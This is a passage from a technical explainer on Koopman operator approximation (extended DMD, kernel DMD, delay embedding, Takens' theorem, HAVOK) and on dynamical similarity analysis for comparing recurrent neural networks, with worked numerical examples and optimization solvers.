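*A Data-Driven Approximation of the Koopman Operator* (Williams, Kevrekidis and Rowley, 2014) applies the same regression to a larger set of observables. In this method, called extended DMD, the analyst chooses a dictionary of functions ψ₁, …, ψ_N, such as polynomials or sines and cosines, and replaces each state x with the vector Ψ(x) of their values at x. The fitted matrix A minimizes the sum of ‖A Ψ(x_k) − Ψ(y_k)‖² over all pairs (x_k, y_k). If w is a row vector with wA = λw, then w Ψ(x) is an approximate eigenfunction of the Koopman operator. Plain DMD is the special case in which the dictionary consists of the state variables.

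With the dictionary x₁, x₂, x₁², three pairs are enough to recover the exact matrix of the example if the three lists Ψ(x_k) are linearly independent. For most systems, no one knows such a dictionary in advance. Williams, Kevrekidis and Rowley assume that the dictionary is rich enough to approximate the leading eigenfunctions, and regard the best choice as an open question. Dictionaries of products also grow quickly with the degree allowed. A network with 50 units has 1,326 products of activities up to degree two, counting the constant, and 23,426 up to degree three.

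Kernel DMD avoids listing the observables. It rewrites the regression to use only the dot products Ψ(x)·Ψ(x′) between pairs of states, which a kernel function computes directly from x and x′. For example, the kernel (1 + x·x′)² gives the dot product for a dictionary of all products of the state variables up to degree two, with fixed weights. The matrices then grow with the number of recorded states instead of the size of the dictionary, and Brunton and colleagues note that this reduces the computation to that of ordinary DMD. The analyst still makes an assumption about the observables by choosing the kernel, which determines the implicit dictionary. Some kernels correspond to infinitely many functions, which can fit any finite set of distinct states exactly, so the method also needs truncation or a penalty on large weights.

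A third approach fits the observables to the data, as in *Extended dynamic mode decomposition with dictionary learning* (2017). In the autoencoder version, one neural network (the encoder) turns the state into a short list of observables, a matrix advances the list by one step, and a second network (the decoder) turns the result back into a state. Training adjusts all three parts to reduce the errors in prediction and reconstruction. Without the reconstruction error, training could settle on constant observables, which follow a linear rule perfectly but carry no information about the state. The method assumes that a few observables with nearly linear dynamics exist and that training finds them. Two training runs on the same data may produce different observables, which complicates comparisons between systems. Several attractors also remain an obstacle, even with a flexible decoder. If the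 encoder is continuous and its outputs follow the linear rule exactly, both resting states of the one-unit memory get the same observables.

### When extended DMD converges

Korda and Mezić (2017), in *On Convergence of Extended Dynamic Mode Decomposition to the Koopman Operator*, study what happens as the data and the dictionary grow, taking one limit at a time. They first let the number of recorded pairs go to infinity while the dictionary stays fixed. The fitted matrix then converges to K_N, which applies K to each observable and replaces the result with the weighted sum of dictionary functions that approximates it with the smallest mean squared error under μ. Here μ is the probability distribution from which the states come. This convergence requires the states to be either independent draws from μ or successive states of an ergodic system, one whose long trajectories visit states in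 the proportions given by μ. It also requires that no nontrivial weighted sum of dictionary functions is zero on a set of states with positive probability.

As the dictionary then grows, K_N u converges to Ku for every observable u with finite mean square, and predictions over any fixed number of steps become exact in the mean-square sense. This requires the dictionary's functions to come from an orthonormal basis of these observables. It also requires K to be bounded, meaning that it can increase the mean square of an observable only by a limited factor. K is unbounded, for example, if f sends a whole region to a single state and μ spreads its probability smoothly. The theorem does not require a finite closed set of observables.

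The guarantee for eigenvalues is weaker. Some subsequence of the eigenvalues of K_N converges, together with its normalized eigenfunctions, but the eigenfunctions converge only weakly. The limit of the eigenvalues is guaranteed to be an eigenvalue of K only if the limit of the eigenfunctions is not zero.

The doubling map shows why this condition matters. With μ uniform and a dictionary of sines and cosines up to frequency N, K_N doubles each frequency and discards anything above N. After a few steps only the constant is left, so the eigenvalues of K_N are 1 and 0. But 0 is not an eigenvalue of K, because K never maps a nonzero observable to zero. The eigenfunctions of K_N with eigenvalue 0 are waves with frequencies between N/2 and N. As N grows, these waves oscillate faster, and their inner products with any fixed observable tend to zero.

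Korda and Mezić also compared eigenvalues with predictions in a numerical test. They used x → 2x² − 1, which is the logistic map in other coordinates, and polynomials up to degree eight. With 100 recorded pairs, the fitted operator's predictions were about as good as those of K_N, and with 1,000 the two sets of predictions almost coincided. Estimating the eigenvalues accurately took far more data, and the test used up to 100,000 pairs. A fitted operator that predicts well may therefore still have inaccurate eigenvalues, which could distort any comparison that relies on them.

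### What conjugacy implies for the operators

Suppose that two systems are conjugate through h, so that h(f(x)) = g(h(x)), and let K_f and K_g be their Koopman operators. The relabelling h also translates observables. If v is an observable of the second system, then v(h(x)) is an observable of the first. The composition operator C_h performs this translation:

(C_h v)(x) = v(h(x))

Godara and colleagues derive the link between the two Koopman operators in one line:

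(C_h K_g v)(x) = v(g(h(x))) = v(h(f(x))) = (K_f C_h v)(x)

Advancing an observable in the second system and then translating it to the first gives the same result as translating it and then advancing it in the first system. So if φ is an eigenfunction of K_g with eigenvalue λ, then φ(h(x)) is an eigenfunction of K_f with the same eigenvalue. The same argument with the inverse of h gives the converse, so the two operators have the same eigenvalues.

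Whether two conjugate systems have the same Koopman eigenvalues depends on which observables the analyst allows. The maps x → 0.9x and x → 0.5x, for example, are topologically conjugate through h(x) = sign(x) |x|^6.58. The eigenfunction y of the second system, with eigenvalue 0.5, corresponds to h(x), which is an eigenfunction of the first system with the same eigenvalue but is not a polynomial. If the analyst allows only polynomials, the first system has the eigenvalues 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, the second has 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and they share only the 1. If the analyst allows all continuous observables, both systems have every number between 0 and 1 as an eigenvalue, since |x|^p is an eigenfunction for every positive p.

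The two systems thus share eigenvalues only if C_h maps the second system's observable space onto the first's. Restricting the observables to smooth functions makes the comparison stricter than topological conjugacy and sensitive to decay rates. This sensitivity is usually desirable for networks that store information.

Even a smooth change of coordinates can take an observable outside a small dictionary. The function h(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂ − x₁²) makes the nonlinear example conjugate to the linear system y₁ → 0.9 y₁, y₂ → 0.5 y₂. This change of coordinates turns polynomials into polynomials, so the two systems have the same full set of Koopman eigenvalues on polynomial observables. But y₂ corresponds to x₂ − x₁², which plain DMD on x₁ and x₂ does not include. DMD returns 0.9 and 0.5 from any two linearly independent states of the linear system, but the eigenvalues it returns for the nonlinear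 system depend on which states are sampled.

For finite dictionaries that do correspond, the link becomes an equation between matrices. Let F and G be the Koopman matrices of the two systems in the dictionaries Φ and Ψ, and let P be the matrix that expresses the translated observables, so that Ψ(h(x)) = P Φ(x). Then PF = GP, and if P is invertible,

G = P F P⁻¹

P need not be a rotation or reflection. Godara and colleagues note that C_h preserves lengths and angles between observables only under extra assumptions, such as h preserving the probability distribution of the states.

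Two systems can have equal eigenvalues without being conjugate. For systems with discrete spectra, Glaz (2024), in *Efficient pseudometrics for data-driven comparisons of nonlinear dynamical systems*, therefore requires a single invertible matrix that turns the first system's fitted operator into the second's and also turns the first system's recorded observables into the second's.

Researchers studying neural networks now seldom choose a dictionary by hand. In *Fast dynamical similarity analysis*, Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025) follow the common practice of using present and past observations as the observables, reducing them by singular value decomposition, and fitting a DMD matrix. They also test a kernel variant.

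## Delay embedding: recovering a system from partial observations

Researchers can read out every unit of an RNN, but they may record only a few hundred of the millions of neurons in a brain circuit. The recorded activity is then only part of the state, and how it changes next may depend on the unrecorded neurons. DMD on the recorded neurons alone can therefore return a wrong rule, however long the recording. Delay embedding compensates for the missing neurons by describing the present state as a stack of present and past observations. This can work because the unrecorded neurons influence the recorded ones, so the recent history of the recorded neurons carries information about the unrecorded ones.

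### A rotation seen through one coordinate

Suppose a system rotates in the plane by w = 30 degrees per step, and the experimenter sees only its horizontal coordinate, y(t) = cos(wt). The series begins 1, 0.87, 0.5, 0, −0.5, −0.87, −1 and repeats every twelve steps.

The simplest linear rule predicts each value from the one before, y(t+1) = a y(t). Over whole turns, least squares gives a = cos(w) ≈ 0.87. With this multiplier, the predicted signal halves about every five steps, although the rotation never loses amplitude. No other multiplier fits better, because a single value does not determine the next one. For example, y equals 0.5 twice per turn, and the next value is 0 if y is falling and 0.87 if y is rising.

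The previous value tells these two cases apart. A standard identity for cosines gives

y(t+1) = 2 cos(w) y(t) − y(t−1)

where 2 cos(w) is about 1.73. The matrix that advances the pair (y(t), y(t−1)) has the rows (1.73, −1) and (1, 0). Its eigenvalues solve λ² − 1.73λ + 1 = 0, so they are 0.87 ± 0.5i, or e^(±iw). They have magnitude 1 and angles of plus and minus 30 degrees, exactly like those of the hidden rotation.

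The delay embedding does not preserve the shape of the original states, which lie on a circle. A plot of y(t−1) against y(t) is an ellipse about 3.7 times as long as it is wide.

### Takens' theorem

In 1981 Takens, in *Detecting strange attractors in turbulence*, proved that this works far beyond rotations. He wanted to know whether a turbulent fluid follows a rule with only a few dimensions, when experimenters had measured its velocity at a single point. His theorem has four conditions:

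- The state space is a compact manifold of dimension m, meaning a smooth, bounded space without missing edge points, such as a circle (m = 1) or the surface of a doughnut (m = 2).
- The update rule f is deterministic and invertible, and f and its inverse are at least twice differentiable.
- The observation y is a twice differentiable function that assigns one number to each state.
- The pair (f, y) is generic.

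Then the map

Φ(x) = (y(x), y(f(x)), …, y(f^(2m)(x)))

is an embedding. Different states give different lists of 2m + 1 values, and both Φ and its inverse are smooth. The list runs forward in time here, but the same values read from the last one backwards are a stack of present and past observations.

"Generic" means that the theorem works for an open and dense set of pairs. An arbitrarily small change to f and y can make any failing pair work, and a working pair still works after any small enough change. *Delay Embeddings for Forced Systems. I. Deterministic Forcing* (Stark, 1999) gives a case in which every observation fails: a fixed point where two independent directions have the same eigenvalue. For example, if two unconnected units both follow x → 0.9x, any weighted sum of their activities is also multiplied by 0.9 at each step, so its history never shows how much each unit contributes.

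The number 2m + 1 comes from counting dimensions. Two curves that cross in a plane still cross after a small nudge, but in three-dimensional space a small nudge separates them. Two m-dimensional pieces typically do not intersect once the surrounding space has at least 2m + 1 dimensions. Fewer values can be enough, as in the rotation, where m is 1 and two values were enough instead of three.

Chaotic attractors often have a fractional dimension. The box-counting dimension D measures how fast the number of small boxes needed to cover a set grows as the boxes shrink. In 1991 Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli proved that, for typical systems and almost every observation, any number of delay coordinates greater than 2D gives different lists for different states on the attractor. "Almost every" is a probabilistic condition, which is more reassuring than a result for an open and dense set of observations,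 because such a set can have a small volume. The Lorenz attractor has a dimension of about 2.06, so five values are enough. This bound depends on the dimension of the attractor, not on the number of neurons. If the activity of a million neurons settles onto a ring, three values of one typical neuron can be enough to locate the state on it.

The rule F = Φ ∘ f ∘ Φ⁻¹ on the delay vectors slides the window forward by one step, so every entry of the new vector except the latest is copied from the previous vector. Since Φ has a smooth inverse, F is smoothly conjugate to f and shares every property that a smooth conjugacy preserves, including, as Stark notes, the rates at which nearby trajectories separate. Distances and angles, however, depend on the observation. Delay vectors from two neurons of the same network can trace quite different shapes, so a measure of state geometry may score them as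 different systems.

### The Hankel matrix and HAVOK

To estimate F from data, the analyst collects successive delay vectors as the columns of a Hankel matrix. The first six values of the rotation, in stacks of three, give

| | Steps 0–2 | Steps 1–3 | Steps 2–4 | Steps 3–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest value | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Middle value | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Newest value | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 |

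The third row is 1.73 times the second minus the first, so the matrix has two independent rows. Its singular values are 1.80, 1.12 and 0, and longer stacks would only add more zeros. The analyst therefore keeps two coordinates per column and regresses each column's coordinates on the previous column's. The resulting 2 × 2 matrix again has the eigenvalues 0.87 ± 0.5i. When several neurons are recorded, each column stacks all their values.

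Engineers and climate scientists had used Hankel matrices for decades when Tu and colleagues first applied DMD to one, according to *Modern Koopman Theory for Dynamical Systems* (2021). Brunton, Brunton and colleagues (2016), in *Chaos as an Intermittently Forced Linear System*, developed a version for chaotic systems, which they called the Hankel alternative view of Koopman (HAVOK):

1. Stack the delays into a Hankel matrix H.
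2. Compute the singular value decomposition H = UΣVᵀ and keep the first r columns of V. These are time series v₁, …, v_r, ordered by how much of the data they account for.
3. Fit a linear rule to the first r − 1 of them, with the last as an outside input:

dv/dt = A v + B v_r

Brunton and colleagues treat v_r as an input because no linear rule predicted it well. They tested the method on the Lorenz system, whose state circles one lobe of the attractor and switches to the other at irregular times. They used one of its three variables to obtain a linear rule for 14 coordinates, with the fifteenth as input. This input stayed near zero most of the time and rose sharply almost one revolution before a switch, though a few switches occurred without this rise. A model fitted to the first 50 time units also reproduced the main switches in the next 50.

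That last result is weaker than it sounds, because the model used v₁₅ values measured from the new data. Without this input, A produces only oscillations that slowly grow or decay, and the irregular switching disappears.

Dynamical similarity analysis also uses delays and the decomposition but leaves out the input. Ostrow and colleagues regress all r coordinates at the next step on all r at the current step, which gives one r × r matrix per system. For 50-unit RNNs trained on the three-bit flip-flop task, they reduced the activity to 10 dimensions, then used 75 delays and rank 100, so that each column of 750 numbers was reduced to 100. They had access to every unit in these networks, so they were not using the delays to make up for unobserved units.

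### Delays as Koopman observables

Delays also supply the observables that a Koopman analysis needs. If K is the Koopman operator and y the recorded observable, the rows of the Hankel matrix contain the values of y, Ky, K²y, … along the trajectory. Arbabi and Mezić (2016), in *Ergodic theory, Dynamic Mode Decomposition and Computation of Spectral Properties*, compare this sequence to the Krylov sequences used to find eigenvalues of large matrices, which are generated by repeatedly applying the matrix to one vector.

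K turns each observable in the list into the next one, so only the last can lead outside the set. If K^N y is a weighted sum of y, Ky, …, K^(N−1) y, the set is closed and the regression can be exact. Consider again the nonlinear system

x₁ → 0.9 x₁
x₂ → 0.5 x₂ + 0.31 x₁²

The history of x₂ alone follows an exact linear rule:

x₂(t+1) = 1.31 x₂(t) − 0.405 x₂(t−1)

The earlier series 3, 1.81, 1.1561 satisfies the rule, since 1.31 × 1.81 − 0.405 × 3 = 1.1561. The rule's eigenvalues, 0.81 and 0.5, are also eigenvalues of the Koopman operator.

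The eigenvalue 0.9 is missing because only the square of x₁ affects x₂. As a result, x₁ and −x₁ produce the same recording of x₂, and adding delays cannot distinguish them. *Data-driven reconstruction of dynamical systems using Takens' Theorem, manifold learning* (2026) warns of this problem for any observation that shares a symmetry of the system. A recording of x₁ gives 0.9 but contains no trace of x₂, because x₂ never influences x₁. Such one-way connections are not generic in Takens' sense, but they may well occur in a brain.

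Kamb, Kaiser and colleagues (2018), in *Time-Delay Observables for Koopman*, prove a general version of the exact case. If the activity is a sum of N Koopman modes, the first N coordinates from the singular value decomposition describe its dynamics exactly. They know of no other family of observables with a similar guarantee. Arbabi and Mezić prove that, for ergodic systems, the eigenvalues from DMD on a Hankel matrix converge to true Koopman eigenvalues as the recording gets longer. This result is stronger than the one for extended DMD, but it assumes that a finite closed set exists.

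Chaotic systems may have no such set. *Delay-coordinate maps, coherence, and approximate spectra of evolution operators* (Giannakis, 2020) constructs observables from delay vectors that behave almost like eigenfunctions, even for systems whose only eigenfunctions are constants. The error bound depends on the length of the delay window. Systems with several attractors remain an obstacle. For example, the one-unit memory x → tanh(2x) has two resting states. Any stack of delays of x distinguishes them, but no finite closed set of continuous observables can, so the stack is never closed.

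Takens' theorem guarantees that the next value is some function of the delay vector, but the linear methods can fit only a linear function, and the true one is usually nonlinear. For the one-unit memory, a single value determines everything that follows, but no number of delays makes the linear rule exact. A linear fit may therefore need many more delays than 2m + 1.

### Choosing the number and spacing of delays

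The dimension m is usually unknown. In 1992 Kennel and colleagues proposed the false-nearest-neighbour test, which estimates from the data how many delays are enough. For each delay vector, the analyst finds its nearest neighbour, adds one more value to both, and checks how much the distance between them grows. If it grows by more than a chosen factor, the two were false neighbours and looked close only because the stack was too short. In the rotation, the two moments at which y is 0.5 are identical in one dimension, but adding a second value moves them 0.87 apart. The analyst lengthens the stack until the fraction of false neighbours is close to zero.

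*Practical implementation of nonlinear time series methods* applies the test to clean data from the Lorenz system and the Hénon map, a chaotic system with two variables. Three values are enough for the Lorenz system and two for the Hénon map, though the Hénon result is less clear with 10 percent noise. *Reliable Estimation of Minimum Embedding Dimension Through Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbors* (2017) points out that the test can also give a finite answer for purely random data, so a finite answer does not show that a deterministic rule exists. The test also does not determine how many delays a linear fit needs, and HAVOK used 15 coordinates for the same Lorenz system.

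The spacing between delays also matters. If the delay is very short, successive values are nearly equal and the delay vectors bunch around the diagonal. Sampling the rotation every 3 degrees instead of every 30 makes the ellipse about 38 times as long as it is wide, and noise of 4 percent of the signal's amplitude is then enough to blur its two sides together. Kamb and colleagues also had trouble when the delay window was short and two eigenvalues nearly coincided. If the delay is very long, the values in a chaotic system are almost unrelated, and in the rotation a delay of twelve 30-degree steps repeats the same value. Analysts often look for a delay at which the correlation or mutual information between the values has dropped but not vanished. *Stable Takens' Embedding Theorem for Non-Uniformly-Sampled Linear Systems* (2026) suggests that mixing short and long delays may help when a system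 has both fast and slow components. These choices also affect the similarity scores that analysts later compute from the fitted operators.

### Noise, short recordings and inputs

*Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited* (2015) notes that the guarantee strictly covers only an infinitely long, noise-free recording of a single system. Each noisy value appears in as many delay vectors as each vector has entries, so longer vectors spread the error further. An embedding may also place two very different states extremely close together. *Stable Takens' Embeddings* (2010) calls the theorem fragile because small imperfections can then cause arbitrarily large errors in the reconstructed state.

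A longer recording helps only if the system visits new states during it. According to *Kolmogorov-Sinai entropies identify optimal observables for prediction and dynamics reconstruction* (2026), one continuous recording typically covers only one region of the state space, which the system never leaves by itself. If a flip-flop network holds the same bits throughout a recording, the data contain no information about its other seven resting states.

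Recording more neurons reduces the number of delays required. *A Takens Embedding under Stochastic Coordinate Erasure* (2026) proves a theorem for recordings in which some channels drop out at each moment. It requires the number of working channels times the number of time points to be at least 2m + 1, so 200 working channels could identify the state without delays if m is at most 99. But the theorem doesn't guarantee accuracy, and when more than one time point is used, it doesn't apply to systems with fixed points, which include most models of memory. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) finds that dynamics reconstructed from very few neurons can differ widely from the true dynamics, even if the analyst knows the underlying equations.

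Inputs violate the assumption that the next state depends only on the present one. Stark explains that treating the network and its input source as one large system does not fix this, because a generic observation of the large system would depend directly on the source, and a recording of the network does not. He therefore proved separate theorems for a system of dimension m that receives input from a deterministic source of dimension n. If the source is unknown, 2(m + n) + 1 values are typically enough to reconstruct both together. If the experimenter knows the state of the source at each step, 2m + 1 values are enough for almost all states of the source. For a one-dimensional system driven by two independent rhythms, these formulas give seven values in the first case and three in the second.

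Sampling the response to a periodic stimulus once per cycle hides how the response changes within the cycle. For example, samples taken exactly every 100 milliseconds during a 10-hertz flicker all fall at the same phase. *Delay Embeddings for Forced Systems. II. Stochastic Forcing* (Stark, Broomhead and Davies, 2003) extended the theory to arbitrary and random inputs. But when the input is unknown and deterministic, the reconstruction also includes the system that generates it, so two copies of the same network can look like different systems if they receive different inputs.

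## Dynamical similarity analysis: aligning two fitted operators

Delay embedding and regression yield one matrix for each system. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which Ostrow and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares two of these matrices by rotating or reflecting one system's coordinates until the matrices match as closely as possible. The remaining difference is the distance. Subtracting the matrices without this alignment would be misleading, because each matrix uses coordinates from its own system's singular value decomposition. The same pattern of activity may be the first coordinate in one system and the second in the other, or have the opposite sign.

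The algorithm has four steps:

1. Sample trajectories from both systems at evenly spaced times. The data can include several conditions and many trials.
2. Delay-embed each trial separately, so that no delay vector runs from one trial into the next, and pool the results into one Hankel matrix per system.
3. Fit an operator of rank r to each Hankel matrix by DMD, A for the first system and B for the second.
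4. Find the orthogonal matrix C that brings CBC⁻¹ as close as possible to A.

The distance is

d(A, B) = min over C of ‖A − CBC⁻¹‖

in the Frobenius norm. Ostrow and colleagues call the last step Procrustes analysis over vector fields.

The two systems may differ in their numbers of units, trials, time steps and delays. Only the rank r has to be the same. Unlike CKA and Procrustes distance, DSA does not need a matching moment in the second recording for every moment in the first, because the analyst fits each operator separately.

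The score also has an angular form, which ranges from 0 to π:

θ(A, B) = min over C of arccos(⟨A, CBC⁻¹⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖))

Here ⟨A, CBC⁻¹⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The same C minimizes both forms, because

‖A − CBC⁻¹‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2⟨A, CBC⁻¹⟩

and C does not affect the two norms. Both forms are therefore smallest when the last term is largest.

The Euclidean (Frobenius) and angular forms treat overall size differently. For example, the Frobenius distance between diag(0.9, 0.5) and diag(0.45, 0.25) is about 0.51, where diag(a, b) is the matrix with a and b on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The angle between them is 0 because one matrix is half the other. The angular form therefore misses even a large difference in decay rates if it affects all directions by the same factor. The student code in Ostrow and Murphy's *Tutorial 5* uses the angular form by default. It also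 scales both operators to norm 1 before aligning them, so even its Euclidean option ignores overall size.

### Why C acts on both sides

Ordinary Procrustes analysis multiplies a data matrix by a rotation once, but an operator needs C on one side and C⁻¹ on the other. Suppose the second system follows dx/dt = Bx, and let y = Cx be its state in new coordinates. Then

dy/dt = C dx/dt = CBx = CBC⁻¹y

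The product CBC⁻¹ acts from right to left: C⁻¹ translates the state back into the old coordinates, B gives its velocity there, and C translates the velocity into the new coordinates. If B is drawn as a vector field, CBC⁻¹ moves each arrow to a new place and turns it accordingly, while CB turns each arrow without moving it.

Turning arrows in place can change the dynamics completely. Under dx/dt = −x, every arrow points towards the stable fixed point at zero. If C = −I, the one-sided product reverses every arrow and gives dx/dt = x, so the fixed point becomes unstable. The minus signs cancel in the two-sided product, so the rule stays the same. Ostrow and colleagues illustrate the problem with a line attractor, where a one-sided rotation makes the arrows point away from the line.

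A one-sided alignment would also miss differences in speed. In the earlier example, A rotates by 36 degrees per step and B by 108. Turning B's output back by 72 degrees gives A exactly, so the one-sided distance is 0. In the two-sided product, a rotation C has no effect on B, because rotations of the plane can be applied in any order, and a reflection only reverses B's direction of rotation. The DSA distance is therefore about 1.66, and the angular form is 72 degrees, which is the difference in speed.

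### Operators with the same eigenvalues

Let A = diag(0.9, 0.5), and let B have the rows (0.9, −0.4) and (0, 0.5). Both have the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5. They are related by a shear P with the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), which shifts each state sideways by the value of its second coordinate:

B = PAP⁻¹

The two linear systems are therefore conjugate, but no rotation or reflection turns one into the other. The best C rotates B by 22.5 degrees, which gives the matrix with rows (0.98, −0.20) and (0.20, 0.42). Subtracting this from A leaves entries of about ±0.08 on the diagonal and ±0.20 off it. Their squares add up to 0.094, so the DSA distance is about 0.31. The angular form of the distance is about 0.28 radians, or 16 degrees. Without rotation, the distance would be 0.4.

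The remaining difference comes from the eigenvectors, which are perpendicular for A and 45 degrees apart for B. Rotations and reflections preserve angles, so they cannot remove this difference. DSA therefore depends on the angles between eigenvectors as well as the eigenvalues. If both operators have perpendicular eigenvectors, DSA agrees with a distance based on eigenvalues alone.

Eigenvectors that are not perpendicular can make activity grow before it decays. Every state shrinks by at least 10 percent per step under A, while some states grow by about 1 percent in the first step under B. Making the shear ten times as strong changes the −0.4 in B to −4 without affecting the eigenvalues. The state (0, 1) then moves to (−4, 0.5) in one step and reaches about six times its original length after three steps, before decaying. The DSA distance from A rises to about 3.8, and the angular form to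 about 1.14 radians.

In *DSA*, the guide to their software, Ostrow, Eisen and Kozachkov note that alignment by orthogonal matrices compares such transients as well as eigenvalues. Users who care only about topological conjugacy can compare eigenvalues alone. Godara and colleagues object that orthogonal alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for conjugacy.

Sensitivity to transients is useful when a network relies on them, as when a circuit amplifies a brief input and passes the result on before its activity settles. It is unwelcome when the shear comes from the measurement, for instance because one electrode picks up a mixture of two neurons.

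DSA removes some of these measurement effects before the alignment. The coordinates it takes from the singular value decomposition are uncorrelated and have equal variance, apart from the effect of any nonzero mean. Ostrow and colleagues point out that using these coordinates is equivalent to whitening the data. If the second recording is a sheared copy of the first, y(t) = Px(t), and the analyst keeps all dimensions, then the whitened recordings differ only by a rotation or reflection. Their DSA distance is therefore 0, even though the rule for x is A and the rule for y is B.

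Whitening may not remove the difference if each system generates its own data. For example, when independent noise of equal strength enters both coordinates of each system, the fitted operators are about 0.16 apart, given long recordings and no added delays. The distance of 0.31 applies when A and B are themselves the fitted operators.

### The triangle inequality

Ostrow and colleagues prove that the DSA distance is a metric on operators of equal size, if two operators count as the same whenever a rotation or reflection turns one into the other. The proof uses the fact that multiplying a matrix by an orthogonal matrix, on either side, leaves its Frobenius norm unchanged. The three conditions then follow:

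- The distance is 0 exactly when A = CBC⁻¹ for some orthogonal C, which is what it means here for A and B to be the same.
- Since ‖A − CBC⁻¹‖ = ‖C⁻¹AC − B‖, aligning A with B leaves the same difference as aligning B with A.
- For a third operator D, let C₁ be the best alignment of B with A, and C₂ the best alignment of D with B. Applying C₂ and then C₁ aligns D with A, though perhaps not in the best way.

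The third point gives the triangle inequality:

d(A, D) ≤ ‖A − C₁C₂DC₂⁻¹C₁⁻¹‖
≤ ‖A − C₁BC₁⁻¹‖ + ‖C₁(B − C₂DC₂⁻¹)C₁⁻¹‖
= d(A, B) + d(B, D)

The argument also works for the angular form, because angles satisfy the triangle inequality. Under this form, operators that differ only by a positive factor also count as the same.

The proof requires C to be orthogonal. Ostrow and colleagues mention that analysts interested only in conjugacy can let C range over all invertible matrices, but the distance then loses its metric properties. This would reduce the distance in the shear example to 0. It can also make the distance depend on the order of the two matrices. Let A = diag(0.9, 0.9), and let B have the rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.9). Rescaling one coordinate of B can make the 1 as small as desired, so the distance from A to B is 0. The distance from B to A is 1, because C is then applied to A and leaves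 it unchanged.

The proof covers only operators of equal size, and operators differ in size when the analyst chooses a different rank for each system. *Koopman Operator Based Dynamical Similarity Analysis for Data-driven Quantification of Distance*, an abstract from a 2024 workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, lists a failure of the triangle inequality "among matrices of different dimensions" as one of DSA's problems, which is compatible with the proof. For operators of different sizes, the preprint by Ostrow and colleagues suggested padding the smaller one with zeros, but the published version omits this.

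Padding each pair separately can violate the triangle inequality. For example, the distance between two operators with single entries 0.9 and −0.9 is 1.8. After padding, each is about 0.64 from a third operator, diag(0.45, −0.45), so those two distances add up to only about 1.27.

Padding all three operators to the same size restores the inequality, because the proof then applies. But it reduces the distance between the first two to 1.27, since the alignment can now match both 0.9 and −0.9 with zeros. The distance between two systems would therefore depend on the size of the largest operator in the collection. Using one rank for every system avoids the problem, and the code by Ostrow and Murphy only aligns operators of the same size. The workshop abstract proposes a different distance, which satisfies the inequality even when the sizes differ. In its tests on Lorenz systems, this distance,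 unlike DSA, grouped the systems by their parameters.

### A test with sine waves

To find out whether DSA needs both the delay embedding and the fitted operators, Ostrow and colleagues trained two networks to produce sine waves of various frequencies. One was a vanilla RNN and the other a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network. Both networks produced the waves by moving around limit cycles. Ostrow and colleagues then compared the two networks with and without each ingredient, using angular scores throughout:

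| Method | Delay embedding | Fitted operators | Highly similar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | no | no | no |
| Procrustes distance with delays | yes | no | no |
| DSA without delays | no | yes | no |
| DSA | yes | yes | yes |

The Procrustes distance between the power spectra of the networks' internal activity, which show how strong each frequency is, was 1.41 radians. The largest possible Procrustes angle is about 1.57, so comparing frequency content also failed to detect the similarity.

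DSA may have failed without delays because a linear rule needs two dimensions for each frequency it reproduces. A trained network's activity may occupy too few dimensions for all the frequencies in the task, and delays add more.

The test used only one pair of networks, which were assumed to have the same dynamics because they had learned the same task. A method that gave every pair a low distance would also have passed. Ostrow and colleagues' further tests, on memory, decision and ring-attractor networks, therefore include systems that DSA should tell apart.

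### Searching for the best alignment

Unlike ordinary Procrustes distance, the DSA distance generally has no closed-form solution, because C appears on both sides of B. Computing it therefore requires a numerical search for the best C. The problem is also non-convex, so a search that always moves downhill may stop before it reaches the global minimum.

For example, let A = diag(0.9, 0.5) and B = diag(0.5, 0.9). A quarter turn swaps the two coordinates of B, so the true distance is 0. If the search starts at C = I, the difference is about 0.57 and its slope is zero in every direction C can turn, so gradient descent would not move. A slightly different starting point solves the problem here, but larger operators can also have local minima, where every small turn makes the match worse.

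Any orthogonal C gives a difference at least as large as the true distance. A search that stops too early therefore makes two systems look more different than they are. It can also produce scores that violate the triangle inequality, even for operators of equal size.

Ostrow and colleagues keep C orthogonal during the search by writing it as

C = (I − S)(I + S)⁻¹

where S is any matrix with Sᵀ = −S. Adam, a common gradient-based optimizer, can then adjust S freely. In their experiments the score levelled off after about 200 steps, while the code by Ostrow and Murphy runs 1,500 by default.

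The formula produces rotations but not reflections, so the code repeats the search with two coordinates of B swapped and keeps the better result. In principle, this second run is needed only if r is even, because if r is odd and C is a reflection, −C is a rotation that gives the same CBC⁻¹.

The searches require a lot of computation in large studies. Comparing 240 networks requires 240 fitted operators but 28,680 alignments, one for each pair. Behrad and colleagues developed fastDSA to reduce this computation. It chooses the rank automatically and offers three solvers for the alignment.

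The penalty solver allows C to stop being orthogonal during the search, but adds a cost for doing so:

L(C) = ‖A − CBCᵀ‖² + λ‖CᵀC − I‖²

The parameter λ sets the size of the penalty. At the end, the solver computes the singular value decomposition C = UΣVᵀ and replaces C with UVᵀ, which is orthogonal. If UVᵀ is a reflection, the solver changes one sign to obtain a rotation.

The Riemannian solver treats the orthogonal matrices as a curved surface within the space of all r × r matrices. If G is the gradient of ‖A − CBCᵀ‖² with respect to C, the part of it that runs along the surface is

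R = ½(GCᵀ − CGᵀ)C

The solver takes a step in the direction −R. The surface is curved, so a straight step ends slightly off it, and the solver then maps the result back to an orthogonal matrix.

The Landing solver uses the same direction but replaces the mapping with a gentle pull towards the surface:

C ← C − η(R + λ(CCᵀ − I)C)

Here η is the step size, and λ sets how strongly the second term pulls C toward orthogonality. The second term is zero when C is orthogonal. If C is an orthogonal matrix scaled up by 10 percent, CCᵀ − I is 0.21 I, and the second term shrinks C. The solver has to make C exactly orthogonal only once, after the last step.

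Behrad and colleagues first tested the solvers on pairs of matrices from 2 × 2 to 256 × 256. The second matrix in each pair was a rotated copy of the first, so the true distance was 0. The penalty solver was the fastest, slightly ahead of the Landing solver. The Riemannian solver was faster than the original search on matrices up to about 32 × 32, but slower on large ones.

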